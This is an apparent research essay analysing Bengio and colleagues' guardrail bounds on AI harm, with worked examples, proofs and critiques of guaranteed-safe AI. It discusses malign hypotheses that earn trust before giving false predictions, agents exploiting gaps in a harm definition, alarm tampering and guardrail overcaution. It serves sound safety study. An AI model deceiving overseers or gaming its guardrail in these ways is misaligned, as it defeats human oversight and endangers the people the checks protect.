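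The successor could still wrongly conclude that the street was in decline anyway. Contextualization helps because the new dataset would also record the forecast and its date, so the successor could consider whether the forecast caused the closures. But if every struggling street received such a forecast, the successor might not be able to tell from the records which explanation was right. Withholding the forecast from some of these streets at random would provide a comparison.

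Selection between generations of predictors is harder to control. Bengio and colleagues rule out using deployment results to choose later predictors. A single laboratory can follow that rule, but customers in a market may still select predictors this way. If ten companies sell predictors and customers move to the one whose forecasts come true most often, they make the same choice as a developer who releases ten checkpoints and keeps the best. An auditor who read each company's training code would find nothing wrong.

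## Bounding the risk of a single action

Even with a predictor that has no goals and returns the exact posterior, it is hard to decide whether a guardrail should block an action when the evidence fits several theories equally well, since those theories may differ on whether the action is dangerous. The 2024 bound by Bengio and colleagues is meant for this case. It assumes that a system can calculate each theory's posterior and the probability of harm under it. Introducing the work on an online forum, a co-author agreed that obtaining such a system is the hard part, and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety".

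### Average and worst-case estimates

An AI system that runs a town's water supply proposes a new disinfectant. Ten theories about the chemical fit the data equally well. Nine give a 0.1% chance that it will poison people. The tenth, in which the chemical dissolves lead from old pipes, gives a 30% chance. The average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. If the town tolerates a risk of up to 5%, a guardrail that uses the average will allow the change, even though the actual risk is 30% if the tenth theory is true.

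Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging gives each member an equal vote, so it can fail when the right member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of the danger can't be too low, because the right member's estimate is among those compared. In the abstract of his GS AI seminar talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio lists this minority case among the possible failures even with a perfect posterior.

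If each theory really has a 10% chance of being true, the average is still the right figure for a bet, but it doesn't show how the harm would be distributed. If 1,000 similar towns adopt the disinfectant, the expected number of poisonings is about 31, but the actual number would be about 1 if any of the nine theories is true and about 300 if the tenth is. The average also depends on the weights. A prior that wrongly halved the tenth theory's weight would lower the average to 1.6% and leave the highest estimate at 30%.

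For any action, some conceivable theory predicts disaster, so a guardrail needs a rule for deciding which theories are plausible enough to use. Bengio and colleagues derive one rule for independent data and another for data in which each observation may depend on earlier ones.

### When the data are independent

The first result applies when every observation comes independently from the same distribution, like water samples from randomly chosen taps. It also requires that the theories can be numbered one by one, that the true theory has a prior above zero, and that no two theories give the same probabilities to the observations. Then, with probability one, the true theory's posterior approaches 100% as data accumulate, so from some point on it stays higher than any other theory's.

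The true theory gains on each rival because, on average, every observation favours it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the fair theory starts with a probability of 1% and a theory that gives heads 90% starts with 99%. Each toss raises the natural logarithm of the ratio of the fair theory's probability to its rival's by 0.51 on average. The fair theory starts 4.6 behind on this scale, so it typically catches up after about nine tosses.

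The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as its bound. Here is the calculation for the disinfectant at a later stage, with three theories left:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.600 | 0.2% | 0.00120 |
| Mild irritant | 0.395 | 1% | 0.00395 |
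| Dissolves lead | 0.005 | 30% | 0.00150 |

The rule picks "mild irritant", so the bound is 1%. If the chemical does dissolve lead, the bound is thirty times too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that such an error can't happen once the true theory has the highest posterior. Write T for the true theory, C for the theory that the rule picks, P for a posterior and h for a probability of harm:

P(T) × h(C) ≥ P(C) × h(C) ≥ P(T) × h(T)

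The first inequality holds because T has the highest posterior, and the second because C has the largest product. Dividing by P(T) gives h(C) ≥ h(T), so the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

The town can't tell from the proof when it has reached that point. The proof also assumes that all theories make different predictions about the observations, which rules out pairs like "harmless" and "toxic when heated" in the earlier example, where the additive was only tested cold. And an agent's own choices affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent.

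### When observations depend on earlier ones

The second result allows for dependent data and for theories that make identical predictions. The true theory may then never come to dominate, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far below its prior. For any failure rate δ that the developer chooses:

The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior is at most δ.

If the prior is 0.01 and the failure rate is 5%, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.0005.

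The proof tracks the inverse of the posterior, which starts at 1 / 0.01 = 100 in the coin example. Heads lowers the fair theory's probability from 1% to 0.56% and raises the inverse to 179.2. Tails raises the probability to 4.8% and lowers the inverse to 20.8. Since the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the average of 179.2 and 20.8 is 100, the same as the starting value.

The same thing happens with any set of theories. Let p be the true theory's current probability, pⱼ the probability of theory j, and Pⱼ(z) the probability that theory j gives to the next observation z. Bayes' rule makes the new inverse equal to the sum of pⱼPⱼ(z) over all theories, divided by p × P_T(z). To find its average, multiply by the true probability of z, which is P_T(z), and add up over all possible observations:

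Σ_z P_T(z) × [Σⱼ pⱼPⱼ(z)] / [p × P_T(z)] = (1/p) × Σⱼ pⱼ × Σ_z Pⱼ(z) = 1/p

P_T(z) cancels, and the two remaining sums each equal one. If the true theory rules out an observation that other theories allow, the average is lower. So the inverse never rises on average.

Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the inverse of the posterior ever rises very high. If a quantity is never negative and never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching twenty times what a buyer paid, the buyer could expect a profit by waiting for that price and selling. Here, a twentyfold rise would take the inverse from 100 to 2,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.0005. In the coin example,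 six heads at the start would push the posterior of the fair-coin theory below 0.0005, and a fair coin has a 1 in 64 chance of producing them.

A guardrail can therefore use the highest probability of harm among all theories with a posterior of at least 0.0005. Posteriors add up to one, so at most 2,000 theories can qualify. In the table above, "dissolves lead" has a posterior of 0.005, so the guardrail includes it, gets a bound of 30% and blocks the disinfectant. The 5% failure rate covers the whole history, so with a probability of at least 95%, the true theory is included at every moment and the bound holds for every action the guardrail evaluates.

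The paper's list is slightly longer. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. They require α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior. Every theory with a posterior of at least α makes the list, because the combined posterior never exceeds one. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior. In the example this gives 0.00395 / 0.0005, or 790%, which places no limit on the risk.

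No floor higher than δ times the prior holds in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with a case in which the true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of 5% and its only rival gives it 100%. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, there is a 5% chance that this observation occurs and cuts its posterior to about 0.0005, where it stays because the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

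### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Their version has ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. An option's average reward is the number of these features it has, and each reward includes random noise. There are only 1,024 possible lists, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly after each choice.

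If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the threshold near the average reward expected from the best machine, so the most profitable choices are also among the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 plays or if the guardrail rejects all ten machines. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and varied the limit on the estimated probability of an explosion.

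| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true list, which a real system would not know | Near zero at low limits, frequent at a limit of 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Averages over the posterior | None at low limits, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Worst case, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
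| Worst case, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average |
| Worst case, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |

Even with the true list, the guardrail allows many explosions at a limit of 10%, because small risks add up over 25 plays. If every play carried a 10% risk, 93% of episodes would end in an explosion.

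The theorem gives no guarantee at the useful values of α. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee at all, which rules out any value near the middle of the range. In a separate test without a guardrail, the worst-case estimate at larger values of α exceeded the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But most of these overestimates were for safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

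These results come from favourable conditions, because the true list is always among the 1,024 that the agent considers and the posterior is exact. But the setting still violates the assumptions of the rule for independent data, since the agent's past rewards affect its next choice and two different lists can predict the same rewards.

### Giving the truth enough weight

Both results require the true theory to have a prior above zero. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and a system that considers only two theories, say a 60% chance of heads and a 60% chance of tails. The posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If the first theory predicts that an action is safe and the second that it is harmful, the estimate of harm swings too.

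*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the 2024 paper, argues that this requirement makes the guarantee circular. To check that the guarantee holds, a developer would have to show that at least one of the system's theories correctly describes everything about the world that is relevant to harm. The critique holds that this restates the original safety problem, and that the bound provides no assurance if the requirement isn't met.

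The circularity is real, but the second claim is too strong, because a small change to the proof covers a theory that is only approximately right. Its floor falls in proportion to how much less probability it gives the data than the truth does. If its predictions are worse by 0.01 bits per observation, its floor typically drops by a factor of about 1,000 after 1,000 observations. An approximate theory can therefore protect the town for a while, as long as its estimate of harm is not too low, but the protection weakens as data accumulate. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues note that the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. Closeness depends only on the observations, so a theory that predicts every water sample well can still be wrong about lead.

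A tiny prior causes a different problem. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, because each bit halves it. At a 5% failure rate, the guardrail has to take into account every theory with a posterior above 4 × 10⁻³². One of these might be the true theory with an added clause, such as "but the next new chemical will kill everyone". If the clause takes 50 bits, this longer theory is about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the true one. Once the true theory's posterior is close to one, the longer theory's posterior is about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still far above the cut-off. The longer theory fits all past data, so no amount of data will remove it, and the guardrail will block every new chemical.

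Raising the cut-off to 10⁻¹⁰ would exclude the paranoid theory. But the guarantee would then hold only if the true theory had a prior above 2 × 10⁻⁹, which means a description shorter than 29 bits, less than the 32 bits needed to store four characters of ordinary computer text.

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio et al.) lists overcaution first among its open questions and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. This would eliminate theories in which the demonstrated actions are harmful, but not the paranoid theory, which concerns actions that nobody has tried.

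A developer who trusts the prior could consult far fewer theories, for example the smallest group whose posteriors add up to at least 99%. If the prior correctly describes how likely each theory is to be true, this group has at least a 99% chance of containing the true theory. In the disinfectant table, however, "harmless" and "mild irritant" add up to 99.5%, so the guardrail would ignore the lead. The 2024 theorem is more demanding because it has to hold whichever theory is true, even one with a low prior probability.

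### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

A theory might also match the data because someone designed its predictions to win trust. In 2016, Paul Christiano raised this worry about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program and favours short ones. A short program might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses such a method, and make their universe produce predictions that match that person's data. Once the predictions were trusted, the beings could give a false one at a moment of their choosing. If this program were shorter than one that described the same data without this manipulation, the method would give it more weight. Researchers call this the problem of malign priors.

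Using the highest estimate of harm instead of the average helps considerably if a malign theory understates harm. Suppose a malign theory with a posterior of 0.9 gives the disinfectant no chance of causing harm, and the true theory, with a posterior of 0.1, gives it a 30% chance. The weighted average is 3%, so a guardrail with a 5% limit would allow the action. The highest estimate is 30%, so a guardrail that used it would block the action. A malign theory can raise the highest estimate but can't lower it, so it can't get a dangerous action approved while the true theory is on the list. It is also unlikely to push the true theory off the list, because the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average, whatever its rivals predict, even if they are designed to deceive.

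A malign theory can still cause the guardrail to block actions, and it could leave the agent with a single choice by predicting disaster from all the others. The guardrail would allow that remaining action only if the true theory also predicted that it was safe, which limits the damage, but blocking the others can itself be dangerous when an operator needs to act quickly. The worst-case rule protects only the actions that the guardrail checks. When a scientist asks the predictor an ordinary question, the answer is an average over theories, which a malign theory with a large posterior could distort.

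In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that the prior will favour honest theories without hidden agendas. A 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues makes the related argument that most causal mechanisms lack the coordinated structure needed to cause a difficult harm, so mechanisms that have it should occupy a small part of the space of models. But the malign-prior argument is about the prior weight of theories, not their number. A theory that is 20 bits shorter than each of a million others has about as much prior weight as all of them together.

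Nobody has shown that such a theory would have a large weight in a realistic system. Simulating a universe takes enormous computation, so a prior that penalizes long calculations would greatly reduce the theory's weight. The 2026 safety theorem doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that the posterior itself is safe enough behind the guardrail.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

The 2024 bound is part of a wider programme set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In this approach, a world model describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper's 17 authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The paper compares AI to bridge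 building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

In the 2024 bound, the posterior over theories serves as the world model and an event called "harm" as the specification. The verifier checks whether the bound is below the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, which requires the specification to hold in every possible world. They put Bengio's approach at level 2, a learned generator of causal theories, or at level 4 if it passes further checks. A developer can test a level 2 model by seeing whether it gives enough weight to theories that scientists have already proposed. This test only partly answers the charge of circularity, because it would reveal that the model had ruled out lead poisoning but not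 that it lacked a mechanism nobody has thought of.

Andrew Dickson objects that any proof will be about a simplified model, not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes his example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that a guarantee about the physical world would also need detailed data on its initial state.

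The response is that a model can be vague and still correct. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would model human behavior similarly, by specifying a set of things a person might do and requiring the guarantee to hold for all of them. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system when they diverge.

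This works well for a chemical plant with known physical limits but is much harder to apply to people. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the set of possible reactions to a persuasive message includes everything a person might do, the guardrail will block every message. If the set is narrower, someone has to justify what it leaves out. Another commenter called the hope for useful models of this kind "risible" and added that monitoring would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and monitoring tests the model. But if a theory's predictions are accurate until the harm occurs, monitoring will not reveal the flaw in time.

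Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a 0% failure rate. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm, as the 2024 bound does.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous system only needs a model that is accurate for the plan it carries out, while a safety guarantee has to cover every plan that could cause the harm.

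*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe, because errors can also enter through memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can reason about. It cites earlier work that measured the error such simplification introduces. Its agents would learn by interacting with their environment, which the Scientist AI's training rules out.

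### Specifying harm

"Harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest narrower definitions where the application allows, such as a limit on how toxic the molecules from an automated laboratory may be. For general-purpose systems, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formally stating the difference between right and wrong behaviour appears impossible without listing every case. They compared this to writing laws without loopholes.

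The 2024 bound needs harm to be an event that either happens or doesn't, and it needs data that carry information about that event. Harm doesn't need a formal definition, so developers can describe it in ordinary language, and the description can have different meanings under different theories. A week of brown tap water might count as harm under one theory, while only illness might count under another. If both theories are plausible, the worst-case rule applies the stricter reading. This protects the town against a reading that is too lenient but adds to the overcaution, since a broad description will have many strict readings.

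Data about harm also come from instruments and reports, which can fail. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in their definition of harm. The first defines it as people being poisoned, and the second as an alarm recording a poisoning. While the alarm works, the two theories make the same predictions and their relative weights don't change, so a sufficiently cautious guardrail takes both into account. If the first theory also counts disabling the alarm as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with it. Once the alarm has failed, however, each unrecorded poisoning is evidence for the second theory, and the weight of the first may fall quickly.

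In 2026, Bengio and colleagues let the system's designers choose which event counts as harmful. They wrote that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs doesn't have to be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is reasonable for the predictor, whose training doesn't reward finding gaps in the definition, but less reassuring when the guardrail checks an agent that gains from finding them.

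### From the 2024 bound to the 2026 guardrail

Bengio and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 paper in 2025, at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The guardrail in their 2026 paper instead blocks an answer or action only if it raises the odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a threshold on a logarithmic scale. This helps in emergencies. Suppose a dam has a 40% chance of causing a flood if its gate stays shut and a 10% chance if the gate opens. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 5% would block opening the gate, but the 2026 guardrail would allow it because opening the gate lowers the odds of a flood.

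But the 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate, which is an average over theories. With the ten original theories about the disinfectant, it would use 3.1% rather than 30%. In principle, a scaffold could restore the worst-case estimate, because the predictor accepts conditional questions. The scaffold could query the predictor for the probability of the lead theory, and then for the probability of harm if that theory is true.

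The scaffold would first have to find the lead theory. A full theory of the world is too large to search through for every decision, so Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a system might use partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. A neural network could learn to propose them. They have not yet derived a bound for partial explanations. The worst-case guarantee depends on the system consulting every theory above the cut-off. If its search missed the lead theory, it would return a bound of 0.1%.

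## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

The bounds on single actions fail if training has produced a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose errors keep its own guardrail from detecting a particular harm. The main theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance of this. The proof takes a few lines, and the dispute is mostly about the two numbers it uses.

### From one reply to a whole deployment

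Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot with a predictor as its guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, H, such as severe psychological harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Before the chatbot sends a reply, the scaffold asks the predictor how likely H is if the reply goes out and how likely it is if nothing does. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and compares them. If sending the reply would raise the log-odds by α or more, the scaffold withholds it. The guarded predictor is the predictor combined with this rule. (The formal definition covers the predictor's own answers; the example applies the same rule to the chatbot's replies.)

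Suppose the predictor assigns H a probability of 0.10% if the chatbot stays silent and 0.15% if it sends a certain reply. The reply raises the log-odds of H by 0.41, so with α set at 0.1 the scaffold withholds it. If a reply raises the probability only to 0.105%, the log-odds rise by 0.05 and the scaffold sends it.

The whole deployment has a separate limit, A. A predictor is dangerous if the log-odds of H when the guarded predictor handles every query differ by more than A from the log-odds of H when the system never releases anything. If A is 1, a background risk of 0.10% can rise to about 0.27% without exceeding the limit. With a predictor that fails to predict the harm from replies that make users dependent, the risk might reach 2%. That is a rise of 3.0 in log-odds, so the predictor would count as dangerous.

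This definition uses the exact posterior for both probabilities, so a predictor's own optimistic estimates can't make it count as safe. But that posterior is intractable, so nobody can apply the definition directly to a trained predictor. The designers also have to choose the limit A. Lowering it allows less harm but makes more predictors count as dangerous, which makes it harder to argue that dangerous predictors are rare.

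### The theorem and its proof

If we divide the possible values of the training error J into narrow ranges of equal width, a loss band is the set of predictors whose error falls within one range. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but they may make their errors on different questions.

By the theorem, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is at most C × R at every step of training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before any training. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share in any band.

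To prove this, write D for the dangerous predictors, B for a band and νₜ for probabilities at training step t, where step 0 is the random start:

νₜ(D) = Σ νₜ(B) × νₜ(D | B)

 ≤ Σ νₜ(B) × C × ν₀(D | B)

 ≤ C × R × Σ νₜ(B) = C × R

The first line splits the chance of danger by band. The second applies the limit on what training can do within a band, and the third replaces each band's initial share with the largest such share. The chances of being in each band add up to one, so they drop out.

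If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor at a given step is at most one in 1,000. If C is a million, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative because it holds for any procedure.

The bound compares trained networks only with random networks in the same error band. A random network has almost no chance of a low error, while a successfully trained one is almost certain to have it, so training greatly raises the odds of reaching a low band. Comparing within bands keeps this change out of the bound.

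Formally, the theorem requires only that C be finite and that training never reach a set of predictors that had zero probability at the start. If there are finitely many bands and the smallest nonzero dangerous share is one in a billion, C can always be set to a billion, because no share can exceed 100%. But R is also at least one in a billion, so the product of C and R is at least one and the bound is useless. The theorem therefore supports a safety claim only to the extent that there is evidence that both C and R are small.

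The bound also applies to each training step separately, so if a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints from a run, the chance that at least one is dangerous could be up to 1,000 times the bound. This doesn't matter if the developer deploys only the checkpoint from a step fixed in advance, but it does if someone later picks a checkpoint for a reason related to whether it is dangerous.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but adds that its argument is not an absolute guarantee. The paper gives no value for either C or R, so "extremely small" is LawZero's judgement, not a result of the proof. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* makes the stronger claim that the training "does not produce a schemer", meaning a system that hides its aims. The theorem would not support that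 claim even if C and R were known to be small.

### The simpler result in the limit

For readers who doubt that C is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback. Write a(Q) for the rise in log-odds over the whole deployment when predictor Q is behind its guardrail, and P for the exact posterior. If training brings the predictor Qₜ ever closer to P, then:

a(Qₜ) → a(P) ≤ A

This needs convergence and a safe posterior, but it doesn't need dangerous predictors to be rare on the way.

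Accurate probabilities do not quite guarantee a safe deployment, because the guardrail makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the posterior puts the increase from some reply at exactly α. The ideal guardrail withholds the reply, but a predictor whose estimate approaches α from below will release it, however small its error becomes. Setting a slightly stricter limit for the real predictor fixes this. The convergence assumption also allows large errors on a shrinking share of queries, so those queries must not account for most of the harm.

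The main theorem still depends on the posterior being safe. If the posterior were dangerous even with its guardrail in place, predictors very close to it would generally be dangerous too. The dangerous share in the lowest band would then be near 100%, and so would R.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to explain the case for a small R. If one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to find about 100 such moves, then a player who moves at random will win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio measures agency by the negative logarithm of this probability, here about 664 bits, which is the amount of information needed to pick out the winning policies. He argues that predictors able to steer people toward a difficult goal make up a similarly tiny part of the space of all predictors.

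The 2026 paper applies the same reasoning to the chatbot. Gradual psychological harm might take 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Most other errors, such as exaggerating the danger of a harmless reply or misjudging a question about the weather, would not contribute to the harm.

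Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. They also restrict the argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones. If a single misjudged answer could release the instructions for a dangerous pathogen, 1% of predictors in this illustration would be dangerous, and a training factor of 100 would raise the bound to 100%, making it useless.

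### Errors with a common cause

Independence does nearly all the work in the chatbot figure, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A network judges all 10,000 replies with the same weights. Suppose that one predictor in 10,000 treats a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of healthy trust. That single mistake could produce every error the harmful outcome requires. The dangerous share is then about one in 10,000, however many replies are involved:

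| Critical errors needed | Share if errors are independent | Share with a common cause in 1 predictor in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 0.01% |

As the top row shows, the common cause hardly changes the rate of any single error. A tester who measured error rates one reply at a time would see 1.01% instead of 1% and could easily miss the difference.

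The paper replies that broad mistakes raise J and so move a predictor into a higher band. Only localized mistakes leave it in the same band, and few arrangements of them support the same harmful outcome. How well this works depends on how often training questions concern the hazard. Suppose J used the logarithmic score, safety questions had 10% of the weight, and one safety question in 1,000 concerned dependence. If the posterior risk in those cases is 50% and the predictor answers 1%, each error adds 1.61 to the penalty. The average rises by 0.1 × 0.001 × 1.61, or about 0.00016, which is a small change for a predictor with an average error of 0.01. If a tenth of the safety questions concerned dependence, the same mistake would add 0.016 and more than double that average.

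This calculation suggests that requiring many safety questions in training is valuable. But the developers have to ask plenty of questions about each kind of hazard, including kinds they have not thought of.

A shift in the meaning of a word could also act as a common cause. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues argue that only a shift coordinated toward H is dangerous, and that semantic anchoring makes such a shift unlikely. Their argument is plausible for an odd or arbitrary meaning, but less convincing for the earlier example in which "harm" comes to mean "harm that an inspector would notice", because that meaning can be applied consistently to every paraphrase. To make that shift unlikely, the data would have to include enough cases in which inspectors missed a harm and someone else later discovered it.

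### A high-dimensional estimate

The appendix uses a geometric argument instead of multiplying independent errors. It represents a predictor's deviations from the posterior as a vector with one dimension per question. In the simplest version, all predictors in a band have vectors of the same length, and every direction is equally likely. A predictor is dangerous only if an unusually large part of its vector's squared length lies in the dimensions relevant to harm.

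Take 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 are relevant to harm. On average, those 100 contain 1% of the squared length. Suppose that a dangerous predictor needs at least 5%. In so many dimensions the share hardly varies: its standard deviation is about 0.14 percentage points, so 5% is 28 standard deviations above the average. The appendix bounds the chance of reaching a share v when the average is m by

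exp{−(d/2) × [v ln(v/m) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m))]}

where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 10,000, v = 0.05 and m = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 0.0413, the exponent is −206.5, and the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰.

The full bound adds three terms to this exponent. The first is the logarithm of the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The second accounts for real networks not starting out evenly spread over all directions. The third, which the paper calls K, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which training could raise the dangerous share in the band.

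Bengio and colleagues expect the terms for patterns and training to grow with the 100 harm-related dimensions and not with all 10,000. They do not say how fast. If each term is equal to 100 and real networks start out evenly spread, the result is far less reassuring than 10⁻⁹⁰:

| Terms included | Exponent | Bound on the dangerous share |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | −206.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Geometry and number of patterns | −106.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
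| Geometry, patterns and training | −6.5 | About 1 in 650 |

If the two added terms were 110 each, the exponent would be positive and the bound would exceed 100%. A training effect of 206.5, which multiplies the dangerous share by about 10⁹⁰, would cancel the geometric term by itself. An effect that large is possible because training strongly affects where a network's errors end up.

The estimate also depends on the assumption that all directions are equally likely. Suppose J gives each harm-related question a sixth of the weight of the others. A predictor can then make larger errors on those questions for the same total, and those questions will typically account for 5.7% of the squared length. An ordinary predictor in the band then exceeds the 5% threshold. If J instead gives them six times the weight of the others, the typical share falls to about 0.2%, and dangerous predictors become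 even rarer than originally estimated. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that J hardly penalizes. A developer can guard against this by choosing the weights, but only for questions already known to be relevant to harm.

Random initialization may help or hurt. Bengio and colleagues note that new networks can be initialized to give answers near 50%, whereas missing a danger typically means giving it a low probability, so the starting point is biased away from danger. But their guardrail compares the probability of H with and without sending a reply. An untrained network that answers about 50% in both cases shows no increase, so the scaffold releases every reply. Those uninformative answers might do little damage if the network only answered questions rather than checking another system's actions.

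A single bad band of this kind would make the main theorem's bound useless, because R is the largest share in any band. The appendix avoids this by calculating a separate bound for each band and weighting it by the chance that training is in that band, so predictors that nobody would deploy no longer affect the result.

### What training can do within a band

The argument for a small C relies on consequence invariance, under which nothing in the objective favors the dangerous predictors. Training can then concentrate on them only by accident, through properties that do affect training, such as the size of the gradients (the values that determine how training changes each weight) or the pattern of remaining errors.

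K measures the worst such accident. Suppose one in a million predictors in a band is dangerous, but the share is one in 1,000 among those with a certain pattern of gradients, which is 1,000 times higher. If no other pattern is associated with a larger increase, training can raise the dangerous share by a factor of at most 1,000, and K is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

This definition gives a useless bound if the properties are too detailed. Two different networks will usually have slightly different gradients, so a complete record of the gradients could identify each network. Some records would then belong only to dangerous networks, the worst-case factor would be a million, and the bound would be 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is conservative, and point out that safety depends on the average extra weight that training gives to dangerous predictors. But that average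 is the enrichment itself, which someone still has to show is small.

Training could concentrate errors in harmful places even if the predictor has no hidden goal, because networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones. In the 10,000-question example, suppose that after training the average squared error is six times as large on the 100 harm-related questions as on the ordinary ones. Most trained predictors in the band would then have more than 5% of their squared error on the harm-related questions, although only about one in 10⁹⁰ of the random predictors did. Some of these errors might be overestimates of risk, but a network that can't yet recognize a rare hazard will mostly underestimate it, as in the earlier example of one harmful action in a thousand.

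Such a predictor has no goals and has not deceived anyone, but its errors lean in the same direction as a deceptive predictor's. The paper's definition of danger includes it because the definition depends on what happens in deployment, not on its cause. Extra safety questions would help here too, by making the rare hazards more common in training.

Some experimental evidence supports a modest training effect. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) compared how often ordinary training arrives at a particular function with how often random weights would produce it, counting only functions that fit the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. This is close to the comparison that C requires, because the trained and random networks fit the data equally well. But the tasks were small, and the probabilities could be correlated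 across common functions yet differ by a large factor for a group as rare as one in a million.

### Simple functions and counting arguments

Neural networks with random weights produce some functions more often than others. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis showed this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2019), using, among others, small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of this kind, or about 3 × 10³⁸, yet simple ones came up repeatedly. If all were equally likely, even ten billion random networks would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

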